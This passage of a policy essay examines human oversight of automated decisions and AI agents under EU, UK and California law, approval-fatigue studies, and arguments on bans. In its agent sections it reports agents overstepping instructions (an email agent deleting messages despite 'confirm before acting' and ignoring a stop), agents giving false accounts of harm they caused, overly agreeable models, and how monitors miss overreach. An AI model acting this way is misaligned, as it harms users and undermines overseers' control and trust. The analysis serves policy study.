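The AI Act regulates the same decisions through the design of the software. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants, dismissing workers and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, and identify any others that the deployer, the organisation using the system, should put in place.

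The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Where appropriate, they must enable the overseer to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for loan software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that nobody tested it on self-employed applicants, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
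| Remain aware of automation bias | Practise on cases that include wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 means a predicted 20 per cent chance of default |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Approve an applicant whom the software refused |
| Interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop | Halt automatic refusals and send applications to staff |

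A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each output, though the Commission had considered that option. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces it to a 2020 policy paper. That policy paper listed several possible forms of oversight, including validation by a person before a decision takes effect, decisions that take effect at once but that a person could review later, live monitoring, and built-in operating limits. An expert group advising the Commission had suggested that more testing could compensate for less human supervision.

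The final Act leaves most of this choice to providers and deployers. A bank could comply with Article 14 while its software refused loans without anyone approving each refusal, as long as a capable person could monitor the software, reverse its decisions and stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether the bank may refuse loans this way. Companies that misread Article 14 may hire reviewers they do not need, because they think a person must approve every decision, or may treat the article as permission to automate and break the GDPR.

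Griesel and Matschak identify a tension between requiring human oversight and the reason companies buy these systems, which is to save labour by automating decisions. A bank gains little from software if supervising the loan decisions takes as many people as making them once did. The Act's flexibility reduces this problem but makes compliance harder to judge.

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find a person in a crowd. Here it requires a human in the loop, since the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

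The value of the two-person rule depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 16 per cent. If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the figure could stay at 40 per cent. Adding a second reviewer also increases the number of true matches wrongly rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10 per cent of true matches, two independent reviewers will together reject 19 per cent, because either can block a match. That increase is reasonable when a mistake could lead to an innocent person's arrest. However, EU or national lawmakers may waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match can do the most harm in those uses.

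### Why the EU postponed these duties

Article 14 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. An amendment that became law in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This part of the Omnibus passed separately from the GDPR changes.

The Commission's main reason was that companies did not yet have technical standards for how to comply. Some member states had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) said the changes would support companies while keeping the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

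Unions, consumer organisations and civil society groups have called the wider Omnibus package the biggest step backwards for digital rights, Rudl reports. For someone applying for a loan or a job, the delay means another 16 months without a legal guarantee that anyone can effectively oversee the software. The delay may also have a longer effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A later start date therefore lets more systems qualify, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

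The argument for waiting is still serious. If the duties had begun without standards, cautious companies might have paid for useless reviews and careless ones might have called anything oversight. But the delay solves this only if usable guidance arrives in time. The Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In any case, those guidelines would explain only which systems Article 14 covers, not how an overseer should work. In November 2026, McClune complained in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody had said exactly how companies should provide a competent overseer or how anyone would enforce the duty. McClune also argued that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them, because a model may treat ordinary correction as unacceptable and force the user to start over.

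### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. An organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

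The change is small for a lender that already relied on consent or a contract, because its customers had much the same safeguards before. The change matters more to a company that fitted none of the old exceptions, such as an employer with a modest number of applicants. That employer can now automate rejections and offer a review to those who ask.

Reviewing refusals only on request protects fewer people than reviewing every refusal. Suppose software refuses 3,000 loan applications, 300 of them wrongly, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each case and catches half of the wrong refusals. Reviewing every refusal takes 150 hours and corrects 150 errors. If one in ten refused applicants asks for a review, the work takes 15 hours and corrects 15 errors, leaving 285 people wrongly refused. Review on request would work better than this if people with good cases were more likely to ask, and worse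 if those with most to lose, such as people with poor English or little free time, were less likely to.

The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. These provisions make it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, but they also let a minister lower the standard later without a new Act.

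In September 2026, Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights called for the law to be clearer about the safeguards for automated decisions and to protect people better against their misuse. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make that person's involvement meaningful.

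A token reviewer is therefore not enough for either the committee or the Act, but they differ on whether the present safeguards work. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee heard that employers had used AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and that people often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them. People who do not know this are unlikely to ask for a review.

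The committee also found that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. For example, a reviewer at a small lender can reconsider one applicant's income but cannot find out whether the developer trained the software on unrepresentative data. The committee recommends that the law place duties on everyone in the supply chain, require approval before some high-risk systems are used, ban the most dangerous uses and create a single AI regulator. These are only recommendations, and the 2025 Act remains the law.

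### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's legislators have concentrated on employers. In 2025 they passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate an app-based worker's account. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, work samples or witness interviews.

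This review is more demanding than confirming a score. It also suits dismissals well, because the reviewer can find information missing from the software's data. If software flags a warehouse worker for slow packing, a supervisor can find out that the conveyor belt had broken down. The earlier evidence from child protection suggests that human judgement is most useful when people have such extra information.

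SB 7 also required employers to notify workers before and after using these systems. The state's unions sponsored the bill and argued that no one should lose a job because of a decision by an algorithm that no person had checked. Employers' groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, said it would burden businesses that used ordinary workplace software. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He shared the concern about misuse but objected that the notice requirements would cover even harmless tools and that the restrictions were too broad. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked.

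A year later, Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars AI from disciplining or firing workers by itself (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). SB 7 contained the same basic ban, and in 2025 Newsom had objected mainly to the duties attached to it.

As with Article 22, a ban on letting AI decide alone is only as strong as the human review it requires. Under the privacy regulations that Newsom mentioned, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who dismisses 40 drivers in ten minutes would have trouble doing the required analysis.

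### How lawmakers weighed cost against rights

The Commission promised that the Omnibus would reduce costs without weakening anyone's rights. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records the aims of improving competitiveness and preserving the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the promised saving at 5 billion euros by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, including cookie rules and data sharing, so it doesn't show how much of the saving would come from changing Article 22.

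Both promises could hold for Article 22 only where human reviewers were not correcting unfair decisions. Otherwise, a lender that saved money by no longer employing reviewers would leave its customers less well protected. Reviewers at some lenders may not have been correcting such decisions, given how often overseers miss errors, but the Commission would have needed evidence to show this. Turki reports that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment. A study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

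The member states used similar language to defend a more cautious text. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, as saying that the Council's version would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The law firm Noerr reports that the Commission feared the Council's amendments in an earlier draft would undermine simplification and legal certainty. On Article 22, the Council in effect accepted less certainty for companies to keep the prohibition.

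Britain faced a similar trade-off but made the opposite choice. Its data protection regulator must now by law consider innovation and competition as well as privacy, a change Barczentewicz supports. The Joint Committee partly agrees, since it wants lighter duties for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business. But it criticises the government for concentrating on growth, and argues that AI can still contribute to growth when rights are protected.

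Newsom's position depended on the type of decision. He rejected duties that would have applied to a wide range of workplace tools, then accepted a human check on discipline and dismissal. The time spent on such a check is easier to justify because employers dismiss far fewer people than they schedule or monitor, and each mistake can leave someone without an income. If a company with 10,000 workers dismisses 500 a year and spends two hours reviewing each case, the reviews take 1,000 hours a year, or six minutes per employee.

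## Software agents: approving each action or letting them run

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program executes it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. A single task can take hundreds of these steps. An employer that dismisses 500 people a year can spend two hours reviewing each case, but an agent can take 500 actions in little more than an hour.

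Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one. The review takes about 67 minutes for every hour the agent works, so either the reviewer falls behind or the agent has to wait. Reviewing three such agents would take 200 minutes per hour. A reviewer can read a short command in ten seconds but often can't work out what it will do in that time.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a human in the loop important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing, but "often impractical". Some decisions happen too quickly for a person to approve, such as replies in a chat application with millions of users. People also make errors of their own and show automation bias, which makes their approval less useful even when there is time for it. *The 2026 Singapore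 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that as agents' chains of actions grow longer, people cannot approve each action.

### What users do when an agent asks permission

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file, which can lead to the approval fatigue mentioned earlier.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has the largest set of measurements and draws on millions of interactions. New users automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.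 Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and intervening. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure the share of dangerous actions that people stop, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

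Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people refuse dangerous commands. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request, and 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own files, so they had less reason to be careful. The fall may also be partly because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the 97 per cent does not prove inattention, but people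 seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers, supports the same conclusion. In it, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits, but people seldom exaggerate how careless they are.

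Some tools let users turn an approval into a standing permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the user may have approved out of fatigue.

People who approve each action can miss overreach even when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked only 59.6 per cent of the unwanted ones, although the session was too short to tire them. They also blocked 5.9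 per cent of the actions the task required.

These two rates are c and f in the earlier error formula. At these rates, requiring approval for every action reduces the number of errors only if more than about 9 per cent of the agent's actions are unwanted. If 1 per cent were unwanted, an hour of 400 actions would include four unwanted ones. The reviewer would stop two or three of them and wrongly block about 23 of the others. Review could still be worthwhile, because a blocked action may only need to be retried, while an unwanted one may be impossible to undo.

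### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk rises with the control people give up. They rank systems on a five-step scale:

1. The model only produces text.
2. It chooses between paths that programmers have written.
3. It picks a tool and the inputs for it.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop.
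5. It writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can do more for its user. But an early mistake can carry through later steps, and actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to many systems can also do more damage. The researchers find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

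In 1980, American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action. But those people had independent information to check, and a user asked to approve a one-line command usually doesn't.

How much the argument would forbid depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, an agent that can change files in only one folder is not fully autonomous, even if nobody watches it, so their argument does not require banning it. However, their five-step scale omits the condition about constraints and puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary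 coding agents. A legislator who borrowed the term would have to choose between these definitions.

The analysis is also qualitative. It gives reasons to expect more risk at each step but does not estimate how often harm occurs or what the benefits are worth, so it cannot show where the legal limit should be.

### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Two of the same researchers later wrote about how oversight affects the people doing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned.

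Approving dangerous actions could make the next agent worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they may count an approval as a success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and users refuse 14, roughly the rate in Anthropic's test. The other 86 would be recorded as approved. Training on those records would reward the dangerous actions and whatever made them easy to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. The next version might then be harder to oversee.

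Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but have not observed it in a deployed product. Their evidence on lost skills comes largely from other uses of automation, and the medical studies described earlier had mixed results. The evidence for fatigue is stronger. Developers can also interrupt the loop by checking a sample of approvals against an independent judgement of whether the action was right.

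Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas with an agent the user must authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. They recommend breaks, job rotation, regular practice without the AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from an approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. These tests would give an organisation a direct estimate of c, although an employer could misuse them to monitor staff. Several of their proposals reduce the number of decisions a person makes, for example by grouping related actions into one review. Their argument therefore counts against requiring approval for every action as well as against letting agents run unsupervised.

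### The case for autonomy within limits

Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, since interruptions make its product less useful.

Anthropic's best evidence is that few actions seem to need approval. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 400 actions an hour would take about three irreversible ones. Reviewing each of those for a full minute would take about three minutes, compared with 67 minutes to review all 400 actions for ten seconds each. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering,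 where changes are often easy to undo. An agent that writes to customers all day would take far more irreversible actions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is staged permission for software, and the zero-failure rule applies here too. An agent that takes 400 actions an hour completes 3,000 in seven and a half hours. If it has no serious failures in that time, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, which means it could still fail as often as every two and a half hours.

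### Alternatives to approving everything

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for costly or irreversible actions | Payments, permanent deletions and other actions on a list | Dangerous actions that the software classes as routine, and requests that users approve anyway |
| Restricted permissions | Anything that needs access the agent lacks | Misuse of the access it has |
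| Reversible workspace | Unwanted changes to files, including ones nobody foresaw | Leaked data, sent messages and payments |
| Spending limits | Large financial losses | Small unwanted purchases, and harm that costs no money |
| Automated monitoring with human escalation | Many dangerous actions, without fatigue | Actions that the monitor misjudges |
| Later audit | Repeated faults and false reports | The first harm, which has already happened |

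**Requiring approval only for costly or irreversible actions** depends on sorting the actions correctly. Yan built a classifier that sorts agents' tools by their consequences. When Yan simulated a ban on each category of action, the classifier let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have allowed.

Asking less often may not make people more careful. One group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent of unwanted actions, a smaller share than people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison. The "never" rules blocked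 all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, so prohibiting the worst actions is safer than asking about them.

**Restricted permissions** often take the form of a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent.

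Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and lost documents. The harm reached beyond the agent's project in 42 per cent of the cases analysed, so a sandbox confining agents to their project folders would at best have prevented only those. Public reports cannot show how common such failures are. A sandbox can also block legitimate work, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to step outside it push users to turn it off. Bengio and colleagues add that sandboxing is not always possible when a system must act directly in the world.

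**A reversible workspace** holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It could prevent a lot of lasting damage, since users could not fully recover their losses in 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' collection. They built such a workspace and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The test of harmful side effects was small, and the final review can still fail, but it shows the user the actual changes, which are more informative than a list of commands.

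**Spending limits** cap the loss, but they apply whether or not the user wants the purchase. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved $12 of travel insurance and 11 approved a $25 lounge pass, though the task called for neither. A $20 limit per purchase would have stopped the pass but not the insurance, and might have blocked a taxi that the user did want.

**Automated monitoring with human escalation** has the most impressive results, though most come from the company selling it. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while human testers had caught 13.6 per cent of the same commands. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both the check and a person's approval would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but people would have been asked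 to approve every action.

An earlier evaluation, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favourable. The check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, or one or two an hour for the agent in the example. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a human. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

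A monitor's response to a suspicious action matters as much as its ability to notice one. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven unwanted ones to the user. People in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of them, no better than those who had decided on every action. Anthropic's check did better partly because it blocks the action instead of asking the user. A law requiring a person to approve each action would forbid that arrangement, which has been the default for many Claude Code users since August 2026.

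**Later audit** requires records, but only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Auditors should work from the raw log rather than the agent's own summary. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent responded to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in 11 per cent.

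### An agent that did not wait for approval

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Her first instruction was meant to keep a human in the loop, and her second was an attempt to intervene as a human on the loop.

Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing outside the model enforced it. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model had failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. In some long sessions, the software had dropped the instructions from the model's working text to make room.

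If the email service had given the agent read-only access, the agent could have proposed deletions but not carried them out. She could also have refused them if the program running the agent had enforced an approval step. A reversible workspace would have let her restore the messages, while an audit could only have listed what was gone. An oversight mandate would not have saved any of the messages if a company could satisfy it by writing "ask first" in the agent's instructions.

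## Deciding whether a ban on unsupervised operation is justified

An email agent with read-only access cannot delete anything, so legislators have little reason to ban such agents from running unsupervised. Other systems can do harm that no permission setting would limit, and a ban may be right for some of them. Six questions help identify which ones.

### The six questions

1. How severe is the worst harm, and can anyone reverse it? A bank can approve a loan next week that it wrongly refused today, but nobody can reverse a death.
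2. Can many copies fail at once? A careless clerk spoils the files on one desk. A software fault can spoil every file in the country on the same morning.
3. Can anyone test the system's safety beforehand? Testers can measure a failure that happens once in 1,000 loan decisions. They cannot measure one that might happen once in 10,000 years, or foresee everything an attacker will try.
4. Does a human measurably reduce the harm in the time available? The evidence should come from people with the workload and time that the rule would give them in practice, and it should cover severe errors as well as ordinary ones.
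5. What do people lose if the system may not run alone? The loss includes overseers' wages, delayed benefits, missing data and the harm done by whatever people use instead.
6. Would a weaker rule do as well? The alternatives include spending caps, narrower permissions, audits and a right to human review.

| Answers | Rule they point to |
|---|---|
| The worst harm is small or reversible, and copies do not fail together | No mandate, only ordinary liability and a way to complain |
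| The harm is serious, but tests can show that it is rare or a technical limit can contain it | Conditions, such as testing, caps, logs or staged permission |
| The harm is grave and irreversible, tests cannot show that it is rare, people stop much of it in time, and no weaker rule does as well | A ban on unsupervised operation |
| The harm is grave and irreversible, tests cannot show that it is rare, and people cannot stop it in time | A ban on the use itself, or strict technical limits |

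The last row is easy to overlook. Evidence that overseers rarely help is a reason to let the machine run alone only if it is safe enough without them. If it isn't, requiring a supervisor gives false reassurance, and the choice is whether to allow the use at all.

A legislator should compare a ban with the next best rule, not with having no rule. Suppose a company would lose $100,000 a year to errors by its payment agent if nobody restrained it. Having a person approve every payment would cost $60,000 and reduce the losses to $10,000, for a total of $70,000, so approval looks worthwhile compared with no rule. But suppose a cap on payments would cost $5,000 and reduce the losses to $20,000, for a total of $25,000. Compared with the cap, approval would prevent another $10,000 of losses at an extra cost of $55,000.

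### Arguments for a ban

**Precaution.** Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for proof before acting against a grave danger. In the version they adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That version doesn't favour a ban over a cheaper precaution.

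Some people hold a stronger version of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until its supporters have proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. It would forbid driverless cars, because nobody has fully proved them safe, and also keeping human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Sunstein would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

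Even then, a legislator can ask how probable the catastrophe would have to be to justify the rule. If the rule costs B a year and would stop a share s of catastrophes that each do damage D, it is worth its cost when the yearly probability exceeds

B / (s × D)

Suppose a ban on unsupervised operation would cost $2 billion a year, a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and supervisors would stop half of such events. The ban is then worthwhile if the yearly probability of a catastrophe without it is above 0.4 per cent. People who cannot agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above that figure. If supervisors would stop only 5 per cent of the events, the threshold rises to 4 per cent, so even a serious risk may not justify a ban when supervision is ineffective.

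A legislature can lift a ban later but can't undo deaths caused by unsupervised AI, so there is some value in waiting for evidence before allowing it. That value is lost if the ban also stops the research, because the legislature will then know no more next year than it does now. Delay also does irreversible harm if people die of something the system would have prevented.

**Accountability.** People who suffer harm are owed someone who can answer for it, but a law can make the company responsible instead of the overseer, as Britain's does for automated vehicles. The company can at least change the software. Holding the company responsible works less well when the damage would exceed what a company could pay, or when no court is likely to hear the case, as is common in war.

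**The right to a human decision.** Some people believe that a human should make certain decisions even if a machine would make them more accurately. In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harm to third parties. Huq found that none of them justified a general right, partly because human decisions often fall short in the same ways. For example, an official who spends two minutes on a file gives the person little chance to be heard. Huq proposed a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead.

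In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defended human judgment with an argument that applies even if machines are more accurate. In a democracy, they argued, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror could one day be a defendant and decides with that in mind, whereas a machine can never stand trial.

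Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, defend human oversight as the machine's "conscience". They argue that machines have no ethical sensibility and cannot absorb social norms, while people show mercy, which the law deliberately allows for. They would ban machines from making some high-risk judgments and regulate the rest according to risk, but they expect self-driving cars to need little oversight.

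The argument from mercy works for sentencing, parole and dismissal, where the decision-maker has discretion. It is weak where a statute settles who qualifies. It also has a drawback, since what one judge considers mercy another may consider favouritism, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge gains nothing from having a human judge.

If the right to a human decision exists for the sake of the person being judged, that person should be able to waive it. This supports a right to choose a human rather than a ban. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument concerns how citizens govern one another, so under it an individual's consent may not be enough to justify judgment by a machine. Two people could therefore agree that a machine sentences more accurately and still disagree about whether a defendant may choose it.

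### Arguments against a ban

Opponents of a ban point to the harm that people and institutions already do without AI. This is the core of Lobel's case for automation, and RAND's estimate of lives lost by waiting follows the same reasoning. To support this argument, opponents need evidence about what would actually happen under a ban. A patient who can't use a chatbot might see a good therapist, wait six months for one or get no help, and a ban does much more harm in the last case than in the first.

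The evidence that human overseers often add little also weakens the case for many oversight requirements, especially for accurate systems whose errors do little harm. For a dangerous system, it could equally support banning its use even with oversight.

A ban can also stop people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting controlled trials or removing supervision in stages. But this objection to a ban fails where the trial itself could cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. For example, operators should not connect an untested controller to a national power grid to find out whether it causes a blackout.

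Protecting jobs, such as those of truck drivers, is a legitimate but separate reason to require human oversight. None of the six questions covers it, and legislators shouldn't present possible job losses as evidence that unsupervised operation is dangerous.

### Weapons that select and attack targets

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. American policy does not ban such weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. "Appropriate" may mean approving each shot or deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

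The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a treaty that would go further. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, and require that people be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

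States did not meet that deadline, and as of early December 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution on the subject in a General Assembly committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group there had a mandate to draw up elements of an agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one military power can block a text that most states accept.

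For weapons that target people, the answers to most of the six questions are troubling. The harm is death. Thousands of drones may share one fault, and an enemy will look for inputs that fool them, so a good record on a test range gives limited assurance.

Whether a person can help depends on the target. A missile detected 20 kilometres from a ship and travelling at 900 metres a second arrives in about 22 seconds. A person could perhaps approve one shot in that time, but not separate shots at ten missiles. Someone planning an attack on a suspected fighter may have hours to check who else is in the building.

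Human approval can still fail when time is short. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, fired. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the deaths, because the operators made the decision to fire.

These answers support a ban on weapons that choose human targets without a person's judgement about the particular attack. They support allowing missile defences under conditions such as a limited area of operation and a commander who can switch the system off. The main objection to the ban is that it would weaken the armed forces that obey it. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that requires approval may be useless when its side needs it. States may also doubt that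 their enemies will comply, since a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one and inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart.

A weaker rule could keep some of this capability. For example, a commander could let drones attack only tanks, within ten square kilometres and for one hour. Supporters of a full ban would reply that civilians may enter the area during that hour. Some would also oppose a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because they believe no machine should decide to kill a person. Others think potential victims are owed, above all, the lowest chance of being killed by mistake.

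### AI therapy and the Illinois law

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, including drafting treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not use it to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

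Part of the Act imposes an approval duty, and part is stricter than a ban on unsupervised operation, because it bars software from conducting a therapy conversation even if a therapist reads every message as it appears. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

The worst harm is a suicide that a competent therapist might have prevented. Copies of the same model can also fail at the same time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable, which is dangerous when a user has delusions.

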